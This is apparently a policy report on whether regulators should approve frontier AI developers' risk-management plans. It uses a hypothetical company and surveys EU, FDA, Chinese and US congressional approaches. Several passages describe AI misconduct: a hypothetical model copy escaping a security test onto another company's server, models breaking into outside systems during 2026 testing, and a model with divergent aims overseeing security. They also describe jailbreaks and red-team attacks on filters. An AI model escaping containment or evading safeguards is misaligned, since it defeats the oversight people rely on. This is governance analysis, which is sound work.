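In February the regulator's experts receive the complete plan, send written questions, interview staff and rerun a few of the tests. They also need to see Tarn's records and development work because, as Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, an outsider who sends prompts to a commercial model cannot tell how often real users send similar ones, how much the filters contribute to the answers, or whether the company later changes the model.

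Clymer and colleagues also propose that a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that Tarn's system is dangerous, which the regulator would weigh against Tarn's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that industry authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but it doesn't show that paying someone to look for flaws in its safety case is a mistake. A regulator that hears only from Tarn may not notice what Tarn has left out.

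The experts also need a standard to judge the plan against. A definition quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) requires the developer to show that its product stays within the regulator's maximum risk thresholds. Two illustrative limits show how widely these thresholds could differ. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million, though nobody can yet measure a model's risk that precisely. Clymer and colleagues mention a limit of 0.1 percent per deployment period for a catastrophe that might kill thousands. If the period is a year, their limit is 10,000 times looser.

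A regulator would probably start with substitutes. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to rely on broad qualitative statements or on capability thresholds. A developer could also argue that its system is no worse than some baseline, a type of argument that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists. Hadfield suggests that a model should not raise the risk of a bioweapon above the level that non-AI tools already create. Leaving AI out of the baseline is important because, if Tarn could compare its new model with its rivals' latest ones, each company could add a little risk and still pass.

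Even a rough published standard would give developers more guidance than the "unspecified criteria" that, according to ARI (2026), guided the recent American interventions. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that officials later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through informal negotiations.

The regulator can approve the plan, approve it with conditions, or refuse it and give reasons so that Tarn can try again. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so doubt counts against Tarn. The regulator's staff find the capability thresholds sensible but have doubts about the filters that block dangerous biology questions, because only Tarn has tested those filters. In May the regulator approves the plan on the condition that Tarn may not release any model above its biology threshold until an outside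 team has tried to break the filters and the regulator has accepted the results.

While it waits for this first decision, Tarn may keep selling its existing model, but it may not release a new one or begin a training run above a stated size. A stricter law could make Tarn stop selling the existing model too, but that would cut off its customers on the day the law took effect. Later amendments are less disruptive because the old plan stays in force until the regulator approves the new one.

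### Changing an approved plan

In August, Tarn releases a somewhat better model. It is below every threshold, so Tarn updates the safety case and needs no further approval. A law that required approval for every "new model" would soon run into arguments about what that means, since, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers constantly adjust, combine and extend the models they have. For disclosure, they propose regular reports plus a duty to report any major decision that is likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever the company calls it. The same test could determine when Tarn needs approval. But "substantial" would have to mean something measurable, or Tarn would be the judge of its own case. Its plan might sort changes as follows:

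| Change | What Tarn must do |
|---|---|
| Adding or strengthening a safeguard | Make the change and tell the regulator afterwards |
| Releasing a model below all thresholds | Update the safety case, file it and go ahead |
| Training a model beyond the margin in its safety case | Prepare a new case and wait for approval |
| Releasing a model that has crossed a threshold | Wait for approval |
| Letting customers retrain a model, or publishing its weights | Wait for approval |
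| Raising a threshold or weakening a safeguard | Wait for approval |

Tarn can strengthen a safeguard without permission because delay would help nobody. If users find a way around a filter, Tarn should fix it that afternoon. Tarn needs permission to weaken a safeguard because all three leading developers have already retreated from or worked around their own commitments, as ARI notes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

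In December, tests on a model still in training show that it gives novices real help with making a pathogen, which means it has crossed the biology threshold. Tarn informs the regulator within three days and restricts the model to a small internal team, as the plan requires. Tarn can no longer argue that the model is unable to give this help, so it writes a control argument, claiming that filters, identity checks and monitoring will stop users from getting it. The outside team attacks the filters for six weeks and finds two ways through. Tarn closes both and the team tries again. In March of the second year, the regulator allows Tarn to offer the model through its own service but does not let customers retrain it, because retraining could remove the safeguards.

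### Reviews, suspension and appeal

The first scheduled review comes in May, a year after approval. The inspectors compare the plan with what happened. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer whose safety case relies on a certain success rate for refusing harmful requests should track the real rate after release. Tarn assumed in its safety case that its filters would stop 99 percent of dangerous requests. Its records show that they stopped 96 percent, so four times as many got through as predicted. The regulator gives Tarn a month to fix the filters and wants to know why nobody at the company reported the problem.

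Some problems need action before the next scheduled review. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer should also update its case after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards). Clymer and colleagues propose approving a system only for a fixed period, during which auditors would monitor it and revoke its certification if new evidence undermined the case.

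In September a copy of Tarn's model breaks out of a security test and reaches another company's server. Nobody is hurt, but Tarn's plan lists any escape from a test environment as a reason for review. A law that counted only deaths or enormous losses might not require a report. The inspectors learn that everyone at Tarn had assumed the test network had no internet connection, and that the regulator had accepted this assumption in May of the first year without checking it. The regulator now suspends permission for tests of this kind and leaves the rest of the approval in place. In December it accepts an amendment under which a separate team must check the network before each test and be able to disconnect it at any time.

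A suspension has to take effect quickly. For models on sale, Hadfield proposes a national register, with penalties for commercial customers who fail to verify that a model is on it. Suspending a registration would then shut off commercial use, and customers' software might check the register every time it used the model. Her register would not itself require developers to meet a safety standard, but a regulator that approves plans could use it to enforce its decisions. The register would be much less useful if Tarn had published the model's weights, because people could keep running their own copies. The regulator therefore has to settle its doubts before that kind of release.

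Tarn also needs a way to challenge a decision. In Thomas's design for an industry regulator, a disputed finding first goes to talks aimed at fixing the problem. If those fail, it goes to formal adjudication and can then be appealed to the regulator's board, to the government agency that supervises the regulator, and finally to a federal court. This could take many months, so the law should specify whether a suspension stays in force during an appeal. Lifting the suspension would let Tarn keep a dangerous model running just by appealing, but leaving it in force could mean that Tarn wins its case after most of its customers have left.

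### The company, the model or both?

Tarn's regulator approved a plan for the whole company and, later, the release of one model. If it had approved only the plan, Tarn could have decided for itself whether to release the model that crossed the biology threshold. A regulator that licensed only models might have cleared that model without ever asking how Tarn ran its security tests, and would then have had no plan to correct after the escape.

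Tarn's arrangement is compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company. They allow that some duties may concern particular models, provided those duties fit into wider oversight of the company. The duties they describe range from simple transparency to oversight like that of nuclear plants, with operating licences and constant inspection.

The thresholds determine how closely the combination resembles model licensing. If every important new model crosses one, Tarn will need permission for every important release. If models rarely cross one, the regulator will depend almost entirely on having approved a good plan.

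### Government staff or licensed private regulators?

The regulator could be a private organization licensed by the government. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market of such regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then advising OpenAI, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not win clients by being lenient, because the government would audit them and could revoke their licences. Tarn would send its plan to the private regulator it had hired, and officials would check that regulator's work. As Hadfield describes the system in 2026, the government considers a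 company in good standing if its private regulator does.

This is appealing because private regulators could raise money, hire good engineers and invent better tests. But frontier AI is a very small market. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Three private regulators would have two or three clients each, so losing Tarn as a client might cost one of them half its income. Hadfield and Clark hope a worldwide market would support more competitors.

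A bigger problem is measuring the outcome. A government can count car crashes, but if a private regulator's clients have never caused a pandemic, officials can't tell from that record whether the regulator is good at its job or just lucky. They would have to judge its methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to save them from needing. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that delegation can go wrong when governments neglect their part, citing the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

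Thomas proposes a single industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. The libertarian Cato Institute also cites FINRA as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. Membership would be compulsory, so Tarn could not choose a more lenient regulator, and independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. A levy on computing providers would pay for engineers, who cost about $1 million a year each. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same money and freedom, but doubts that it would. Officials would still have to approve the body's rules, because US constitutional doctrine requires government consent before private rules of this kind can take effect.

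*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary process. Developers certified by a government-authorized private body would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on the proposal, the government would periodically review the private bodies' licences. The lawsuit protection would give developers an incentive, perhaps a strong one, to accept oversight, but the scheme is not plan approval because Tarn could decline certification and still release its model.

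### What if the regulator misses its deadline?

Suppose the regulator has 90 days to decide on a complete plan. The law could treat silence as approval, so Tarn could go ahead on day 91 if it had heard nothing. This "deemed approval" protects Tarn from officials who are slow or afraid to commit themselves. But it reverses the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, and an overworked regulator could approve plans that nobody had read. Tarn might even gain by sending thousands of pages or answering questions late, unless the 90-day count pauses while the regulator waits for a reply.

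Without a deadline, the regulator can block a plan by never deciding, which leaves Tarn with no decision to appeal. A reasonable compromise is a deadline that doesn't trigger automatic approval when it passes. After 90 days, Tarn could ask a court to order the regulator to decide, but not to approve the plan. Automatic approval might still suit small amendments, where a mistake would do little damage, but it would be a bad rule for a model that had just crossed a threshold.

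### Release only, or internal use and training too?

Tarn's September escape happened during an internal test, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe less visible risks. A developer could use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without selling access to it. A model whose aims differ from the developer's could also be allowed to build new models or monitor the company's security. Thomas would require even models for internal use to pass safety tests, and would have examiners audit how developers choose data and train models.

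A management plan can set rules for all of a developer's experiments together, so the regulator doesn't have to license each one. For example, it can fix the size of training run that requires testing along the way and name the person who can stop the run. Tarn may train hundreds of small models in a month, and waiting for permission each time would bring its research to a halt. Another good reason not to license every experiment is that, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a model's capabilities are hardest to establish while it is still in training.

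Enforcing such rules would be harder than controlling releases. Hadfield's register relies on customers to check it, and a model that is never released has no customers. The regulator would have to depend on inspections, Tarn's own records and employees willing to report what they had seen.

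## Which AI rules and bills include government approval?

Frontier developers in the United States and the European Union don't need approval for their management plans. However, European law requires approval of something very similar for a few narrower AI products, and American regulators can approve a plan for changing a medical device. China tests chatbots before the public can use them. In the US Congress, the strongest bills of late 2026 would give the government power over individual models but leave management plans largely to the companies.

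### Europe's approved quality systems

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a "high-risk" AI system to have a quality management system. This is effectively a management plan, with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, handling its data, managing its risks, reporting serious incidents and deciding who is accountable. Most providers check their own plans, but under the procedure in Annex VII, an outsider must approve them.

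Suppose a company wants to sell software that judges shoppers' emotions from camera footage. Under the EU AI Act, it applies to a notified body, usually a private certification firm designated by a national government. The company submits its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover, and the technical documentation for each system. The notified body decides whether the procedures meet the act's requirements and must give reasons for its decision. It also examines each system separately. It can see the training data, run its own tests and, if all other checks prove insufficient, inspect the trained model. The company needs both approvals before it can sell the software.

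If the company later wants to change its procedures or add a system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the existing approval still holds. The body also audits the company periodically, at intervals the act doesn't specify, and can retest the software during an audit. A certificate for a system of this kind lasts at most four years. If the software no longer meets the requirements and the company fails to correct it in time, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The company can appeal.

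Annex VII of the EU AI Act provides for plan approval with periodic review, but it applies to only one of the eight areas in which stand-alone AI systems can count as high-risk. That area is biometrics, which includes recognizing people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits and inferring their emotions. Developers of software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers assess their own compliance.

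Even a biometrics company can avoid the notified body if it fully applies the harmonized standards, technical rules written by European standards organizations and recognized by the Commission. It must go through the notified body under Annex VII if those standards don't exist or if it has followed only part of them. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator takes the place of the private firm. European lawmakers therefore treated outside approval mainly as a substitute for an agreed standard. They chose not to require it for frontier models, although the same reasoning would support doing so, since those models have no agreed standard either. An approver without a standard has to find some other basis for its decision.

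The procedure has no track record yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

There is more experience with plan approval under European medical device law. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients already needs a notified body's certificate, whether or not it uses AI. The body approves the manufacturer's quality system, audits it at least once every 12 months, and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Some AI companies have therefore needed plan approval for years, although the rules were written for scanners and pacemakers as much as for software that learns.

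### Permission to change a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked on a different problem, how to approve a product that keeps changing. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change, so a strict reading of the rule would discourage companies from improving their products.

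In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve changes ahead of time, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the application for the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without asking again. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test
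- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, measuring its performance and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which introduced the idea, gives the example of software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain the software on new hospital data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. The manufacturer tells the FDA in advance how it will retrain and test the software. If the retrained software passes, the manufacturer releases it and keeps a record.

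Now suppose the retrained software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer can't sell it as a predictor without another FDA review, because the FDA approved a plan for a better alarm, and a prediction is a new claim that doctors might act on in new ways.

The plan works much like Tarn's table of changes, but the FDA has an easier job. A heart monitor has a stated use, and its manufacturer can list most of the changes it plans to make. A frontier developer often doesn't know what a new model will be able to do before training it, so its plan has to rely on if-then commitments.

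The FDA also has no power to approve how a company is run. Each plan covers a particular device, and the FDA doesn't re-examine it on a fixed schedule. Manufacturers have been slow to use the option. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and only a small minority of them had such a plan.

### What the FDA learned from assessing companies

The FDA also tried an approach closer to regulating the firm. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Verily, for a pilot called Pre-Cert. FDA staff would assess whether a company had a good record and culture in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that passed could bring lower-risk software to market with a shorter review or none, and would share data on how the software performed in use.

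The pilot ended in 2022 without a permanent program. The FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Congress had told the agency to review devices, and it couldn't judge their makers instead. It had to run the pilot through an ordinary route for approving new types of device, so it could try the idea on only a few products.

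The pilot never got far enough to show whether patients of certified companies were any safer, so I don't think it proves that assessing companies doesn't work.

The lesson for AI law is that a regulator can judge companies only if the legislature explicitly gives it that power. The legislature also has to decide whether a good assessment replaces the review of each product or is required in addition to it. Pre-Cert offered companies fewer product reviews in return for a good assessment, whereas most proposals for frontier AI would add a duty where none exists.

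### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring government consent for chatbots in general. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The rules don't cover research or internal use if the public has no access.

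The authorities test a service as part of its filing, and the company can't launch it until they accept the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

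The system shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before launch. It is much weaker evidence that a government can approve plans for catastrophic risk. The 31 risks are mainly about content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and an official can judge an answer on those subjects by reading it. The standard also covers some of the company's own procedures, including where its training data came from, but the decision applies only to the service about to open to the public.

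### From licensing to transparency and back

American proposals for government approval go back to 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an independent body. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and certify to a new state office that they were complying, but not to wait for the office to approve the protocol. Wiener dropped the office that August after criticism from Anthropic and others, and narrowed the state's power to sue before a model had caused harm. The final bill still required a protocol, a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed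 it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require an audit.

Members of Congress have continued to propose a federal gatekeeper for AI. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a new bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The bill would impose a testing duty but leave permanent rules for later. The U.S. Senate text gives the energy secretary 360 days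 to recommend a lasting framework to Congress and requires the program to develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

### FRONTIER: minimum contents and private auditors

The bill with the longest history comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report incidents and hire auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The auditors would be independent verifiers licensed by CAISI, which would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The draft would also have overridden state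 laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that this provision had already brought Trahan significant criticism. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

On July 23 the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which moved most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, lists this official's tasks as writing rules, receiving incident reports and registrations, and licensing and overseeing the verifiers. The list does not include approving developers' plans, but the official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for their contents.

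That power would help with the developer that promises only to "take appropriate precautions". The Under Secretary could issue a rule that every plan must name its precautions and say who tests them, which the vague plan would then break. But someone would still have to notice the breach and act on it. A plan might also meet the minimum requirements by naming a precaution and a tester, yet rely on a filter that doesn't work.

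The July bill would give the government more information than the state laws do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident don't require any harm. One of these is losing control of a model, so an escape like the one at Tarn could be reportable. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The bill would also set up a public register of large developers and have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies they check.

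The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including one its developer uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Until the Secretary issued such an order, the developer could run the model without anyone's approval.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

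### SAFE AI: government testers with a veto

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the outline would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

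The draft's strongest controls apply to models. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

This veto is weaker than an approval requirement, because the developer can go ahead if officials do nothing. The difference is smaller if the law makes the developer wait for testing to finish, because the testers can then delay a release by taking longer. The difference matters most when officials have tested a model and are still unsure about it.

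One provision comes close to requiring approval of part of a plan. CAISI could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. As in other management-based regulation, the company would set its own limits and have to keep to them. This amounts to approval if CAISI can reject a limit it finds too generous, because the company would then need its consent on one of the most important points in the plan. If CAISI can only insist that some limit exists, a company could set one so high that it never reached it.

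### MONITOR: approval for each model

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of what his news release calls a major AI safety package. The bill is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would test models under an evaluation system run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

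In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law requiring every AI company to have them. Such monitors could watch a company between releases, but the approval is tied to release and would not have covered Tarn's security test.

MONITOR would give the administration's informal control of releases a legal basis. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, got a "green light" for a wide launch in July. A statute could at least specify what developers had to show and whom they could appeal to.

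| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the government approves** | Neither plans nor models | Neither as a general rule, but it can veto models | Each advanced model |
| **Who sets the standard** | Commerce sets minimum contents for plans (July text); no binding safety standard | The government, for models | New Commerce regulator |
| **Who tests or audits** | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers |
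| **When the outside check happens** | During audits of the developer | Before internal use and before release | Before release |
| **Who can stop a release** | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July text) | Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| **Effect on stronger state laws** | None | None | None |

None of the three makes approval of the whole plan the main control. MONITOR includes government approval, but of the model rather than the plan. FRONTIER focuses on the company and its plan but does not include approval. A sponsor could combine the two fairly easily by letting FRONTIER's Under Secretary reject a plan that failed the minimum requirements and forbidding the developer to release new models until it had fixed the plan.

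### Weaker proposals, and the calendar

In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove for a model that nobody had used yet. The bill would also have let evaluators work without a license and overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

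In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that fell somewhere in between. Stan reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and the company can be held responsible if it doesn't. It can cover a company's conduct as a whole, as a management plan does, but a court usually decides what was reasonable after something has gone wrong.

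Timing may matter as much as any of these powers. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028, some months after Illinois starts requiring audits. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and might otherwise approve models it didn't understand. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring developers to submit their existing frameworks immediately, since large developers have already written them.

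Any of the bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will need to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The bills would then need either enough votes to override a veto or the signature of President Trump, who specified in his June order that it could not be used to authorize mandatory licensing.

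## When does approval add more than it costs, in theory?

Most of the arguments for and against requiring a regulator to approve a company's plans come from legal scholars and economists and predate frontier AI developers. Approval lets a regulator stop a bad plan before it does harm, but it also delays good plans and costs money, and the regulator sometimes makes mistakes. Whether approval is worthwhile depends mainly on how many bad plans would be corrected without it and how much damage the rest could do.

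### Private rules with public force

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist Braithwaite (1982) proposed a scheme very close to plan approval, drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. Each company writes its own rules on matters such as safety, pollution or accounting. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and citizens' groups can comment. Breaking an approved rule is then an offence. An internal compliance group enforces the rules day to day. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face prosecution. Government inspectors mainly check that the group is tough and independent.

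His main reason was that a rule written for every company suits few of them. Many countries told companies to keep "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so vague that a company could easily find an expert to defend its books. But detailed rules that suited a bank would have been wrong for a factory. A rule for one company can be both short and specific, which makes a breach easier to prove. A regulator applies the same idea when it makes a developer replace "appropriate precautions" with a named test.

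Braithwaite also thought such rules could change faster. An agency could let one company try a better method without worrying that every other company would demand the same exemption. If researchers discovered a new danger, all companies would have to write new rules at once, and willing companies would already be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. He expected companies to take their own rules more seriously and to catch more violations than the government could. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the company's headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

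Braithwaite acknowledged that an agency would have to approve far more rules than before, but said American officials needed only a couple of days' work to approve most coal mines' plans for roof supports, ventilation and dust, though an innovative plan could take thirty days. About 90 percent of the dust plans were agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. He took this as evidence that approval need not take much work, but it also points to a risk, since a company can fill in a questionnaire without doing much planning. The workload matters less for frontier AI, because a regulator would oversee so few developers that it could spend much longer than thirty days on each plan.

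Braithwaite had more trouble answering the concern that companies would capture the process. Campaigners who would fight a weak national standard may never hear about a weak permit for one factory. He concluded that some limits, such as the amount of dust in a coal mine, should be national and non-negotiable. He conceded that company lawyers would spend more time on the rules than any official could, and would slip things past the agency. He said there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies evade every other kind of rule too. No one could fully guarantee the compliance group's independence either, because managers can punish awkward colleagues with small budgets and bad offices. He therefore recommended a mix of methods, with some direct government inspection even for large companies.

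### When is a plan better than a fixed rule?

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for regulating through firms' own plans, known as management-based regulation, is strongest when firms differ and results are hard to measure. A rule that prescribes a technology works well if firms are alike and their methods stay the same, and a rule that sets a result works well if the government can measure that result cheaply. Hadfield and Clark observed in 2023 that nearly all AI rules, whether mandatory or voluntary, were management-based.

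Frontier developers build broadly similar models, so they differ from one another less than meat plants do. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variety, and frontier AI clearly varies in that sense. Its worst harms are also very hard to measure because catastrophes are rare. Tests can measure more common harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice to people in a crisis, fairly directly, so a performance rule may be enough for those.

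This argument supports requiring a plan. Coglianese and Lazer give four further considerations for deciding whether the regulator should also approve it. Involving the regulator early is more useful if nobody can define a good plan in advance, if firms would otherwise hide data or plan only on paper, or if the regulator's staff have expertise that would help firms plan. But approval adds expense, because the regulator still has to inspect firms afterwards. The first two reasons for approval seem to apply strongly to frontier developers. Whether the third applies depends on whom the regulator can hire.

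Coglianese and Lazer also show how a law that enforces plans can discourage planning. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that studying its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would choose not to do the study. The law therefore has to require the study as well as the fix, and the regulator needs to see the data behind the plan.

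*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets an unexamined product stay on the market. The firm then doesn't investigate, because evidence of harm could only bring it a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products. The ban should encourage the firm to investigate, but the fines that would best control the regulator's own decisions take all the firm's profit, so it gains nothing by investigating.

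Figueroa and colleagues find that the law can restore the incentive to investigate risks by letting the regulator ban a product without proof of harm where the expected harm is small, or by limiting fines where it is large. Plan approval works somewhat like such a ban, because a developer that has not investigated its risks does not get permission. By the same logic, a developer that reports a danger needs a realistic way to get approval afterwards, because developers would have a reason to stop looking for dangers if reporting them always led to refusal.

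### Why not wait for harm and let the victims sue?

Liability is the obvious alternative to approval. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator reviews its plans. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and the administrative costs of each. Companies usually know their own risks best, which favors liability. The case for regulating before harm occurs is strongest when a company could not pay or would probably escape a lawsuit.

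Shavell (1984) formalizes these points in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. The socially optimal level of spending minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that faces only liability instead minimizes x + p(x) · r · min(h, y), where r is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets. For example, suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and there is an even chance that the victims could trace the harm and sue. The developer would expect to pay $25 billion if the accident happened, or 2.5 percent of the damage, so it would spend too little on prevention.

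Regulation's weakness in the model is that the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Shavell concludes that using both regulation and liability is usually best, because liability can push the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard. But liability adds nothing to regulation if companies would avoid paying for most of the harm they cause. Catastrophic AI risk looks closest to that case, though liability could still do a lot to prevent harms that a rich developer can afford to pay for. Plan approval might also reduce the problem of the single standard, because the regulator judges each developer's own risks, provided that the developer describes them honestly in its plan.

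Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add the passage of time. In their model, a firm first tests a product at its own expense. If the product goes on sale, the firm and the regulator keep learning about it and can still take it off the market. Without regulation, the firm would start selling immediately and never withdraw the product.

Henry and colleagues find that the best combination of approval, later withdrawal and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If those benefits are small, the regulator should set its approval and withdrawal standards at the levels ideal for society, and liability should discourage the firm from spending too long testing doubtful products. If the benefits are large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the firm has too little reason to keep testing. The law should then remove liability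 and make both standards somewhat more lenient than the ideal, so that the firm doesn't give up too early.

The model behind this result assumes that testing does no harm, that everyone sees the test results, and that withdrawing a product ends the damage. None of these assumptions is reliably true of frontier AI. AI models broke into other organizations' systems during testing in the summer of 2026, developers keep many results private, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A developer might cite the result in favor of lenient approval because AI could have very large wider benefits, but these differences weaken that argument.

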